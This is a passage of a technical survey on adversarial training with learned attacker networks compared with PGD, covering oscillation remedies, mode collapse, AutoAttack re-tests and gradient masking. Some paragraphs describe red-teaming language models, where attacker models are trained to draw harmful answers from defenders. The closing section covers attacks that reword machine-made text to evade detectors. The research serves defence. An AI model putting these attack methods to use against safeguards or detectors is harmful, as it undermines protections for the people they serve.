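$$F(\theta, \phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi)\|^2$$

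Penalizing the attacker's gradient prevents the zigzag that Wang and Yu describe. A classifier step may lower the loss but leave the attacker with a large gradient, so the attacker's next step easily raises the loss again. The penalty favours classifier weights where this gradient is small, so the attacker can't raise the loss as quickly. It doesn't move the saddle points, because the attacker's gradient is already zero there. However, the gradient can also be small because the attacker is stuck on a poor perturbation, so the penalty could encourage gradient masking.

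In the example with the loss $uv$, the attacker's slope is $u$, so the penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}u^2$ and adds $\gamma u$ to the classifier's slope. With a weight of 1 and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_t \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is 0.91 and the eigenvalues are complex, so the players still circle the solution, but in the long run their distance from it shrinks by about 4.6% per step, a factor of $\sqrt{0.91} \approx 0.954$. A single step can still increase the distance. For example, the players move from $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.1, 1)$, which is slightly further away.

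The weight matters a good deal:

| Penalty weight | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5% |
| 0.1 | none |
| 1 | −4.6% |
| 2 | −10.0% |
| 10 | −1.0% |

With a weight of 0.1, the matrix is the same as for alternating steps without a penalty. Alternating steps therefore already make the classifier's update account for one attacker step in advance, which stops the outward spiral but not the circling. With a weight of 10, the penalty holds $u$ so close to zero that the attacker has almost no slope to follow, and $v$ returns to zero very slowly.

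The penalty takes extra computation because its gradient contains second derivatives. Wang and Yu approximate them by moving the attacker's weights slightly along $\nabla_\phi F$ and measuring how much the classifier's gradient changes. This adds one gradient for the attacker's weights and a second one for the classifier's, so a classifier step takes roughly three gradient computations instead of one. They found this faster than computing the second derivatives exactly. The move has to be large enough to avoid numerical errors, and they set it to a tenth of the attacker's step size. Their penalty weight is 0.01, while Hamm and Mehra use 1.

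The table gives the error rates from Hamm and Mehra's comparison of the penalty with plain alternation on handwritten digits. They tested each finished classifier with a newly trained attack network and with FGSM, which neither classifier had seen in training:

| Budget | New network, penalty | New network, plain | FGSM, penalty | FGSM, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
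| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| 0.4 | 36.4% | 89.7% | 7.9% | 33.4% |

The penalty makes little difference at the two smaller budgets but a very large one at 0.4. The gain at 0.4 also extends to FGSM, so the penalty did more than adapt the classifier to one attacker. Hamm and Mehra report no repeated runs, and the jump between budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 is abrupt enough that part of it could be chance.

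On CIFAR-10, the penalty had no clear effect. Across four budgets, a new attack network caused error rates of 23.9% to 26.6% with the penalty and 23.8% to 25.8% without it. An undefended classifier of this design misclassifies 22.2% of clean images, so the attack networks did little damage to either classifier. An attacker that weak may not change the classifier enough to cause the cycling that the penalty is meant to correct.

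Shugart and Altschuler found that gradient steps can converge on $uv$ without any penalty if some of the step sizes are negative. In the first of two steps, the classifier moves forward and the attacker moves backward, lowering the loss instead of raising it. In the second step they swap roles. With step sizes of $h$ and $-h$, the two steps together give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & h \\ h & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -h \\ -h & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - h^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 - h^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

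The forward and backward moves cancel except for a small remainder, which moves the players straight toward the solution. With $h = 0.1$, each pair of steps shrinks the distance by 1%. Shugart and Altschuler show that their method approximates consensus optimisation without needing second derivatives. Consensus optimisation is an established way to train GANs that penalises the gradients of both players. The schedule above fails when the slopes are not linear. For nonlinear slopes, they let one player, chosen at random, step backward and then forward while the other takes a single forward step. They prove that this version converges if the loss is convex for the classifier and concave for the attacker, a condition that neural networks don't meet.

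No method can be both fast and guaranteed to work for all smooth losses. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, consider algorithms that can evaluate the loss and its gradient at any point. For some losses, any such algorithm needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of weights, even to find a point where neither player can improve noticeably by a small move. This holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between evaluations. When a single player minimises a smooth loss, by contrast, gradient descent finds a comparable point with an error of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations. The exponential bound is a worst-case result, and the game between a particular classifier and its attacker may be much easier. But a remedy that works on one dataset may fail on another,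 as the penalty's results on digits and CIFAR-10 suggest.

### When the attacker can't keep up

Training can also stall without oscillating, because the classifier improves faster than the attacker. When Wang and Yu updated both networks simultaneously, training could reach points where the attacker seemed unable to improve, although further gradient steps on its weights would have made it stronger. At such a point the classifier's training loss is low and training looks complete, but the classifier has only learned to resist a weak attacker.

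An attacker that lags behind the classifier can set training back as well as slow it. According to Jiang and colleagues, training on an inexact perturbation can move the classifier in a completely wrong direction. For example, if the toy detector has weights $(2, 0.5)$, a budget of 0.4 and the input $(0.6, 0.2)$ with label +1, the worst perturbed input is $(0.2, -0.2)$, which has a score of 0.30. If the attacker learned its perturbation when the second weight was still negative, it produces $(0.2, 0.6)$ instead. One detector step on that outdated input, with a learning rate of 1, increases both weights but lowers the worst-case score to 0.27. The same step on the true worst input would have raised it to 0.33.

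The most direct remedy is to give the attacker more steps. Wang and Yu run all five attacker steps on the same batch of images, so that the attacker learns high-loss perturbations for the images the classifier will train on next. On handwritten digits, even more steps improved robustness, and they ran 25 for each classifier step. This takes more computation than training against ten-step PGD, which they used for comparison.

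*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) analyses the extreme version of this remedy for games played over many moves. In this version, the inner player nearly completes its maximisation before the outer player takes each step. The analysis relies on a condition that rules out poor local maxima for the inner player. An attacker network's loss may well have such maxima, so even a very long run of attacker steps could end at a weak attack.

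Using separate learning rates for the classifier and attacker requires no extra passes. Jiang and colleagues train the classifier by gradient descent with momentum, starting from a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after epochs 30, 60 and 90. The attacker uses Adam with a constant rate of 0.001. By the last ten epochs, the ratio of the attacker's rate to the classifier's is 1,000 times what it was at the start. Wang and Yu also lower only the classifier's rate, by a factor of ten halfway through training. Good settings take some searching to find, and a classifier with a low learning rate needs more steps to train. Neither paper tests the schedule separately from its other choices, so it's hard to know how much the schedule contributes.

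Extra steps and faster learning rates help an attacker keep up, but they don't cure the cycle in $uv$. With five attacker steps of 0.1 before each classifier step, the update matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & -0.1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is still exactly 1. The players only circle faster, once every 28 rounds instead of every 63. This may be why Wang and Yu use the penalty as well as the extra steps.

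An attacker can also start too weak to learn anything, particularly when its only signal is whether an attack succeeded. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains two language models against each other, one writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and the other learning to refuse them. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen defender, with additional rewards because successes are rare at first. The two models then take turns training, each while the other is frozen. The defender is also rewarded for answering harmless prompts, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything. The clean-image loss in Wang and Yu's objective serves a similar purpose for a classifier.

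### When the attacker loses its variety

Training an attacker only to do damage doesn't reward it for keeping a variety of working attacks when one works best. The attacker may end up producing only a few patterns, a failure that GAN researchers call mode collapse. The classifier then learns to resist those patterns but remains vulnerable to others or becomes vulnerable to them again. In an extreme case of mode collapse, the image attackers trained against a frozen classifier added nearly the same perturbation to every photograph.

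The most detailed recent measurements come from language models. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs and rewarded the attacker only for success. Tava measured variety as the distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the attacks had lost 37% to 39% of their initial variety, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate on test requests against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the drop in variety comes from the attacks growing longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar representations. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%.

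In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava froze the defender to test whether it causes the narrowing by closing off one attack after another. The attacks narrowed faster, so a learning defender delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker kept 50% of its initial variety against a frozen defender and 89% against a learning one.

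The reward probably causes the attacks to become less varied. In every update that Tava examined from the earlier runs, successful attacks were less varied than attacks overall, so an attacker that imitates its successes narrows its range. Attacks similar to earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those similar to earlier failures. The difference between frozen and learning defenders is still tentative because each condition had only one run, but it agrees with Baytaş and Deb's result that an image attacker given noise as input kept its variety throughout joint training.

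A loss term that rewards variety, like the one Jang and colleagues used, works against collapse. Keeping a pool of past attackers and training the classifier on perturbations from all of them is meant to reduce forgetting, since old attacks stay in the training data after the current attacker stops producing them.

In Balcan and colleagues' example, the weight would stop changing sign if the classifier retrained on a pool of all the attacks so far instead of only the newest. The first attack moves the feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the second moves it to 0.3. The pool's average is then 0.1, so the weight is positive and the third attack again produces −0.1. The pool's average is now smaller but still positive, so the fourth attack does the same. The four averages then add up to zero, so the classifier stops using the feature and the attacker can no longer gain anything from it.

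Storing the old attackers takes memory, and running them takes computation. Many of them will also do little harm to the current classifier, so it learns nothing new from part of each batch. Hamm and Mehra propose a stricter version, in which the classifier always trains on the most damaging of several kinds of attack. They left it for future work because it needs so much computation.

Wang and Yu ran the closest experiment to training against a pool of past attackers. They trained classifiers on a fixed collection of perturbations computed in advance, which is a weaker remedy than a pool because the collection never grows. Against white-box PGD, these classifiers did even worse on other datasets than on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was 0% on handwritten digits and 2.74% on house numbers, compared with 87.09% and 37.97% for joint training.

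In transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on the fixed collection was more accurate against PGD perturbations from another undefended network (85.19% vs. 79.48%) but less accurate against those from a PGD-trained network (67.41% vs. 74.04%). Wang and Yu conclude that it is still an open question whether a fixed set of attacks or an adapting attacker protects better against transfer attacks.

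## Learned attacks compared with fixed gradient attacks

Researchers can use an attack to measure how badly a finished classifier fails or to supply training examples that make a classifier more robust, but an attack that is good for one purpose isn't always good for the other. In Wang and Yu's experiments, the label-fed attacker did less damage to a fixed classifier than the wide image-fed one, but joint training with the label-fed attacker gave a slightly more robust classifier.

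### Damage to a finished classifier

The largest advantage of a learned attack over a fixed gradient attack was on handwritten digits. Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier against FGSM, with a penalty on how sensitive its loss was to small changes in the input. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the classifier's error rate was 8.5% under FGSM and 95.6% under an attack network trained against that classifier.

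The comparison was uneven because FGSM computes one gradient per image, while the network had 30,000 training steps to learn to fool this classifier. Hamm and Mehra report no multi-step gradient attack on this classifier, so the result doesn't show that the network would have beaten PGD.

The classifier's resistance to FGSM was also suspicious. The 8.5% error rate is the highest over several sets of FGSM examples, some computed on other networks. Examples computed on the classifier itself caused an error rate of only 2.7%, compared with 8.2% for examples computed on an undefended network. A white-box attack should cause more errors than a transfer attack, so FGSM was probably weak here because the classifier's gradients were misleading. A classifier that Mądry's group trained against PGD keeps 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget three times as large.

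In these CIFAR-10 tests, the attack network beat FGSM only on classifiers trained against FGSM, and not at every perturbation budget. On an undefended classifier with a budget of 0.05, FGSM caused a 76.6% error rate and the network 50.4%. On the classifier trained against FGSM, the network caused a lower error rate than FGSM at 0.05 (34.3% vs. 48.1%) but a higher one at 0.08 (60.7% vs. 46.2%).

Xiong and Hsieh provide a fairer comparison, because their learned optimiser and PGD both compute one gradient per step. The table gives the accuracy of two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

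| Attack | VGG-16 | Wide residual network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 42.32% | 46.64% |
| Learned optimiser, 10 steps | 41.07% | 45.41% |
| Learned optimiser, 40 steps | 40.70% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 40.75% | 45.13% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 42.26% | 46.64% |
| Jang and colleagues' generator, 10 steps | 43.55% | 48.46% |

At ten steps the learned rule is about 1.2 points stronger than PGD, and its lead in loss is largest in the first few steps. The rule was learned in joint training with a different classifier, so it carries over to networks it wasn't trained with. But a hundred PGD steps are slightly stronger than ten learned ones. The learned optimiser needs 40 steps to match them on VGG-16, which saves at most 60% of the gradient computations, and less if PGD nears its full strength well before its hundredth step. The much larger generator of Jang and colleagues is weaker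 than ten-step PGD on both classifiers.

An attacker that reads the classifier's gradients can come close to the strength of PGD using only one or two gradients. Jiang and colleagues tested each of their classifiers with the attacker it had trained against, which should favour the classifier. Both attackers were stronger than 20-step PGD and weaker than 100-step PGD. The one-step attacker lowered accuracy to 49.68%, compared with 51.17% for 20-step PGD and 47.72% for 100-step PGD. The two-step attacker lowered it to 52.71%, compared with 54.32% and 52.12%.

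*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* comes closest to measuring the amortisation gap for attackers that receive gradients as input. It compares an attack that fits a separate distribution of perturbations to each image with one that uses a generator network to output the same kind of distribution. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 49.97% under the first attack, 50.46% under the second and 50.03% under 20-step PGD. On an undefended classifier, accuracy was 0% under the first attack and 9.24% under the second.

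The gap is thus half a point on the robust classifier and nine points on the undefended one. Wang and Yu's wide image-only attacker showed the opposite pattern, falling short of PGD by five points on an undefended classifier and 30 on a PGD-trained one. Adversarial training may explain both results. It tends to make a classifier's loss smoother, so the two gradients that the generator receives are informative across the whole perturbation budget. An image-only attacker doesn't receive gradients as input, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about which perturbations work for each kind of image.

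None of these comparisons uses the best fixed attack. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 published classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, the version that was most often strongest left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Choosing the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%, replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on ratios of score differences lowered it to 50.47%, and making both changes lowered it to 48.53%. Replacing one hand-written loss with another therefore reduced accuracy more than learning the update rule did for Xiong and Hsieh, although the choice of loss matters more than usual here because some of these classifiers have misleading gradients. On Xiong and Hsieh's VGG-16 classifier trained with TRADES, ten steps of the learned attack left 48.38% accuracy, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses score differences, left 45.94%.

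### Training against a network or against PGD

Wang and Yu trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker network and against ten-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of 8/256. They used a small classifier, which is a standard residual network, and a wide one with ten times as many filters in each layer. For the transfer tests, they computed PGD perturbations on separately trained copies of the small or wide classifier.

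| Test | Small, PGD | Small, network | Wide, PGD | Wide, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.30% | 91.08% | 83.50% | 91.32% |
| White-box FGSM | 47.63% | 72.81% | 67.92% | 73.77% |
| White-box PGD, 10 steps | 41.16% | 44.28% | 60.15% | 49.55% |
| Transfer from an undefended copy | 74.23% | 79.48% | 82.96% | 81.65% |
| Transfer from a PGD-trained copy | 55.72% | 74.04% | 68.82% | 76.00% |
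| Transfer from a network-trained copy | 73.09% | 66.74% | 78.59% | 62.71% |

On the small classifier, training against the attacker network looks better than PGD training by almost every measure. Clean accuracy is nearly 16 points higher, and accuracy under white-box PGD is three points higher. On the wide classifier, PGD training leads by almost 11 points under white-box PGD, although its clean accuracy is still eight points lower. The ranking under white-box PGD therefore reverses with size, although Wang and Yu write that the relative strengths of the methods are similar at both sizes. They attribute the small network's poor result with PGD training to too little capacity to fit both clean images and very hard perturbations, and the wide network's improvement is consistent with that.

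There is also a reason to doubt the 44.28%. Wang and Yu write that PGD training gives the best accuracy under PGD on this test, which contradicts their table. Their claim would be true if the figure were 33.38%, the result for the same attacker design in their other experiment, so the table may contain an error, or the main run may have been unusually lucky.

PGD training gave higher accuracy under white-box PGD attack in every other setting tested. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 92.92%, compared with 87.09% for training with the attacker network, which took 25 steps per classifier step. On CIFAR-100 with the wide classifier, the figures were 38.36% and 30.27%. PGD training also led on house numbers and on CIFAR-100 with the small classifier. Training with the attacker network consistently gave higher clean accuracy, with 80.21% compared with 66.68% on CIFAR-100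 with the wide classifier. Baytaş and Deb reach the same overall judgement of the method in their review of earlier work.

How much the clean accuracy is worth depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs to the wide CIFAR-10 classifiers comes from a white-box PGD attacker. Training with the network gives the higher overall accuracy when

$$91.32(1-p) + 49.55p \;>\; 83.50(1-p) + 60.15p,$$

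which holds for $p$ below about 0.42. Someone who expects attacks to be rare should prefer the network-trained classifier, at least if 49.55% is close to its true robust accuracy. Someone whose attackers can choose when and how often to strike shouldn't.

Wang and Yu's main aim was resistance to transfer attacks, and which training method resists them better depends on where the perturbations come from. Each classifier is usually weakest against perturbations from a copy trained in the same way. For the small classifier, training with the attacker network gives higher worst-case accuracy than PGD training, 66.74% compared with 55.72%. For the wide classifier, PGD training gives the higher worst-case accuracy, 68.82% compared with 62.71%. On digits, the two methods differ by less than a percentage point in every transfer test.

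Wang and Yu suggest that a defender could benefit from hiding the training method. This protection is fragile, since an attacker can train copies of the classifier with several methods and try perturbations from each.

### Two opposite results for image-only attackers

When Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier jointly with an image-only attacker, 20-step PGD reduced the classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.01%. Wang and Yu's wide classifier kept 49.55% accuracy under ten-step PGD with nearly the same perturbation budget. Differences in the tests, the networks or the training might explain the gap.

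The tests can't explain much of it. Wang and Yu use ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, and Jiang and colleagues use twenty steps, each about a tenth of the budget, so either attack can move a pixel from its original value to the limit. More steps might lower Wang and Yu's figures, as they did for Baytaş and Deb's noise-fed classifier, but they are unlikely to reduce them to zero.

The size of the classifier doesn't explain it either, because both groups used wide residual networks. The attackers differ more. Jiang and colleagues' attacker keeps the image at full resolution. If each of its residual blocks has the usual two convolutions, every output value depends on a window of 17 by 17 pixels, about a quarter of the image. Wang and Yu's attacker shrinks the image to an 8-by-8 grid and processes it further at that size, so every output value can depend on the whole image. An attacker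 limited to a small window may be less able to identify the object and so to find a harmful perturbation, though identifying the object can't be essential, because Wang and Yu's noise-fed attacker never receives the image and the classifier trained with it still reached 35.16% under PGD.

That leaves the training procedure as the most likely cause. Wang and Yu take five attacker steps on each batch and add a gradient-norm penalty. Jiang and colleagues take one step and use no penalty, so their classifier may have become too strong for the attacker. The classifier lost almost no clean accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. Wang and Yu have published their code, and running it with one attacker step and no penalty would test the explanation.

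Neither result has had a thorough independent check. Croce and Hein's 2020 AutoAttack tests don't include either group's classifiers. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* reports a failed attempt to reproduce Jiang and colleagues' gradient-fed results, which is the closest thing to a re-test of their work. There seems to have been no similar attempt for Wang and Yu's image-only training.

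### Gradient masking

The strength of the test matters because a classifier can defeat a gradient attack without being robust. In an earlier example, multiplying the toy detector's weights by four misled a learned attacker. It did not defeat FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient, but a larger factor does.

Multiplying the weights $(2, -1)$ by 200 leaves the detector's classification of every input unchanged, but raises its score on $(0.6, 0.2)$ from 1 to 200. The slope of the loss is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks commonly use is about $10^{-45}$, so the gradient rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The perturbation $(-0.4, 0.4)$ would still fool the detector, lowering its score to −40.

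The same thing happens with more classes. Let $z_i$ be the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that the classifier computes from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the true class $y$, both $1 - p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are almost zero, so the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made PGD work much better.

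They therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. If $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5 but reduces the factor $1 - p_y$ in the cross-entropy gradient from 0.13 to about $10^{-87}$. The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't be applied unchanged to a two-class detector.

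Vanishing gradients are only one kind of masking. The loss may also be so uneven that its gradient at the original image points away from the perturbations that cause errors. Rescaling the classifier's scores doesn't help in that case, so a reliable test needs attacks that work in different ways.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that the user doesn't choose:

1. The first is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and takes 100 in all. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it then continues from the best point so far.
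2. The second uses the same search with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a particular wrong class. It runs once for each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
3. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and then checks whether it fits the budget. It also tries nine wrong classes.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 evaluations of the classifier and no gradients, so misleading gradients can't stop it.

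Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The resulting accuracy is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

They applied it to 49 published classifiers that use no randomness. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one classifier, and more than ten points lower for 13. No single attack would have been enough. Automatic PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy as much as 89 points higher than the strongest attack on the same classifier did, while the targeted DLR search left it at most 12 points higher.

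### What the re-tests found

Of these defences, only the one by Jang and colleagues was trained with a learned attacker of the kind discussed here. The table compares it with three classifiers trained against fixed attacks. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on digits.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Reported robust | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group, PGD | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
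| CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues, learned generator | 78.91% | 37.40% | 34.95% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| CIFAR-10, one gradient step from a random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Digits, Mądry's group, PGD | 98.53% | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Digits, Jang and colleagues, learned generator | 98.47% | 94.61% | 87.99% |

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues' classifier loses about as much accuracy as the PGD-trained one, so its original test was reasonably reliable. It is nine points less robust, however, and ranks 18th of the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at that budget. The learned generator may not account for the whole difference. When Xiong and Hsieh trained the same wide residual network with both methods, the generator-trained version was less than a point behind, though on VGG-16 the gap was more than six points.

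On digits, Jang and colleagues had reported a lead of five points over Mądry's group, but in the re-test with AutoAttack their classifier trailed by half a point. Nearly all of the drop came from Square Attack, which lowered accuracy to 88.00%, while none of the three attacks that use gradients got below 93.56%. Square Attack was also the strongest attack on the other eight digit classifiers, with one tie, so the pattern isn't limited to classifiers trained with a learned attacker. But its lead over the best gradient attack was larger here than on any of those eight, which suggests that this classifier's gradients were less useful for finding adversarial examples.

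The largest drop in accuracy in the table is for adversarial interpolation training, whose attack is a hand-written gradient step on the classifier's internal features. Under Automatic PGD with cross-entropy, this classifier kept 71.40% accuracy, slightly above the originally reported figure. Switching the same search to the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 37.54%, exposing a weakness that more steps with cross-entropy would not have revealed.

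This matters for learned attackers because Jiang and colleagues got their highest score by modifying the same method. When they replaced its gradient step with an attacker network, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 75.33% to 80.87%. The re-test covers only the original method, and subtracting 32 points from 80.87% would not give a corrected figure for their version, because the attacker network may have reduced the weakness or added to it.

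Their own tests can't settle this, however. The lowest accuracy they measured for the original method was 61.69%, under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is 25 points above the AutoAttack result for a similar classifier. Tests that overestimate the original method's robustness by this much aren't good evidence that the attacker network improves it. Like the original method, the version with the attacker network is less accurate under Carlini–Wagner (73.46%) than under 100-step PGD (79.20%).

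### Failures of training with fixed attacks

Training against fixed gradient attacks has produced failures at least as bad. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against a version of FGSM reached 93.80% accuracy on clean images and 79.86% under FGSM, but only 0.12% under 20-step PGD. Anyone who tested it only with FGSM would have thought it far more robust than any classifier trained with PGD.

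The collapse is possible because FGSM always jumps to the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss along the attack's direction is 0.3 at the original image, 2.5 halfway to the edge and 0.2 at the edge. FGSM passes over the peak and lands where the loss is low, so training has little loss to reduce. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak. Training against FGSM favors this loss shape because it lowers the training loss as effectively as real robustness would.

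Starting the single step from a random point within the budget can prevent the collapse, because the classifier can't rely on the attack always ending in the same place. One can also stop training as soon as accuracy under PGD begins to fall. The fourth row of the table above shows a classifier that Wong and colleagues trained in 2020 with one step from a random start. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, 43.21%, is less than a point below that of the classifier Mądry's group trained with seven steps, but its clean accuracy is almost four points lower.

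Training with some more elaborate fixed attacks also led classifiers to overfit to one kind of test. Feature scattering perturbs a whole batch to move its internal features as far as possible from those of the clean images, much as Baytaş and Deb's attacker does, but with a hand-written gradient step. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.6%, which AutoAttack reduced to 36.64%. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* reports nearly the same figure, 37.45%, from a separate evaluation using an attack that pushes an image's features towards those of images from other classes. Robust accuracy for bilateral adversarial training, which alters the labels as well as the images, fell from 58.6% to 29.35%.

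A classifier's reported robustness can be accurate or inflated whether it was trained against a fixed attack or a learned one. Most of the classifiers that remained robust when tested in 2020 had been trained with multi-step PGD or a close variant. The most robust of them had also been trained on additional images, and the best reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the 2026 RobustBench leaderboard still relies on a fixed training attack. It reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and is based on a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with PGD, the TRADES loss and an enormous number of synthetic images. A later method, MeanSparse, raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in its internal features after training. These gains came from scale, data and the change after training, while the training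 attack was still designed by hand. They show that a model can top the leaderboard without a learned attacker, but not that a learned attacker would do worse at the same scale.

### Robustness for the same computation

The strongest argument for replacing PGD with a learned attacker is speed. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, the generator receives the image and two gradients, one computed at the original image and one after an FGSM step. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel's perturbation, and the method draws a random sample from the resulting distribution. The generator's objective includes a small reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, to keep the distribution from collapsing onto a single perturbation.

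The last column of the table gives the training time relative to seven-step PGD, and the one before it the share of images that the CIFAR-10 classifier gets right under all of six attacks:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | All six attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.91% | 50.03% | 48.26% | 1 |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.89% | 52.18% | 50.56% | about 5 |
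| Generator, mean and deviation | 87.82% | 51.95% | 50.04% | about 0.5 |
| Generator with random input | 88.00% | 52.28% | 49.81% | about 0.5 |

The generators give better results than PGD on every measure in about half the time. The saving makes sense because the method computes two gradients instead of seven, and running the generator takes up only part of the time saved. The third row shows that amortisation in training, which shares one network across all images instead of fitting each image separately, lowers robustness by half a point but makes training about ten times faster. The method's designers suspect that the generator's limited capacity causes the drop in robustness.

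These scores are fairly trustworthy, even though they don't come from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein re-tested two of the classifiers in this evaluation with AutoAttack. The public classifier from Mądry's group had 44.89% accuracy under the six attacks and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The gap was equally small for feature scattering. An attack that estimates gradients only from the classifier's outputs reduced the accuracy of the generator-trained classifiers less than the white-box attacks did, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

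Better training settings for the PGD baseline, however, remove most of the gain in robustness. With early stopping and a carefully chosen weight decay for all the methods, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.20% with PGD training and 54.58% and 54.43% with the two generators. Clean accuracy was still about one point higher with the generators. These results therefore support a claim of equal robustness in roughly half the training time, on a dataset of small photographs.

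Xiong and Hsieh's optimiser adds one to two points of robustness but takes more than twice as long. LAS-AT keeps PGD and learns only its settings. When it updates its network rarely, it gains about as much robustness under AutoAttack and takes 40% longer.

PGD with seven or ten steps may also be the wrong baseline for a method promoted for its speed. The comparison of generators with PGD omits training with one gradient step from a random start, which needs only about two passes through the classifier per batch. That is fewer than any attacker needs if it computes two gradients and then trains the classifier on the result. If the AutoAttack score of 43.21% for single-step training is typical, this method loses about a point of robustness and some clean accuracy compared with PGD, but it doesn't require building, tuning and stabilizing a second network.

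## Detectors of machine-made text, images and video

Attackers in this work mostly alter only machine-made inputs, because usually only people passing off such content as real or their own have a reason to disguise it. For example, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay may reword it to avoid detection. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of correctly detected machine-made inputs that the detector misses after the attack. If a detector catches 90% of machine-written texts and an attack succeeds on 10% of those it catches, it still detects 81% of all machine-written texts.

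The attack success rate does not count false alarms. A detector that labels every text "machine-written" is useless but has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without figures on how often the detector mislabels human writing.

The perturbation budget also has to change for text, because an attack on a text detector should preserve meaning, which no simple formula measures. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may keep the meaning even if it changes nearly every word. Researchers use substitutes, such as the share of words changed or the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, but none of these is a firm limit like $\epsilon$. For images and video, the attack should preserve the picture. A per-pixel limit still works there, although some methods only penalize the attacker for visible differences.

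### Why gradients stop at the words

An image attacker learns from the gradient of the detector's loss, passed back through the altered pixels. The gradient can't pass through text in the same way, because a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Suppose it gives "big" a probability of 0.60 and "large" 0.40, and picks the more likely word. A small change in its weights may shift these to 0.59 and 0.41, but the output is still "big", so the detector's loss doesn't change. The slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the loss jumps where the chosen word changes.

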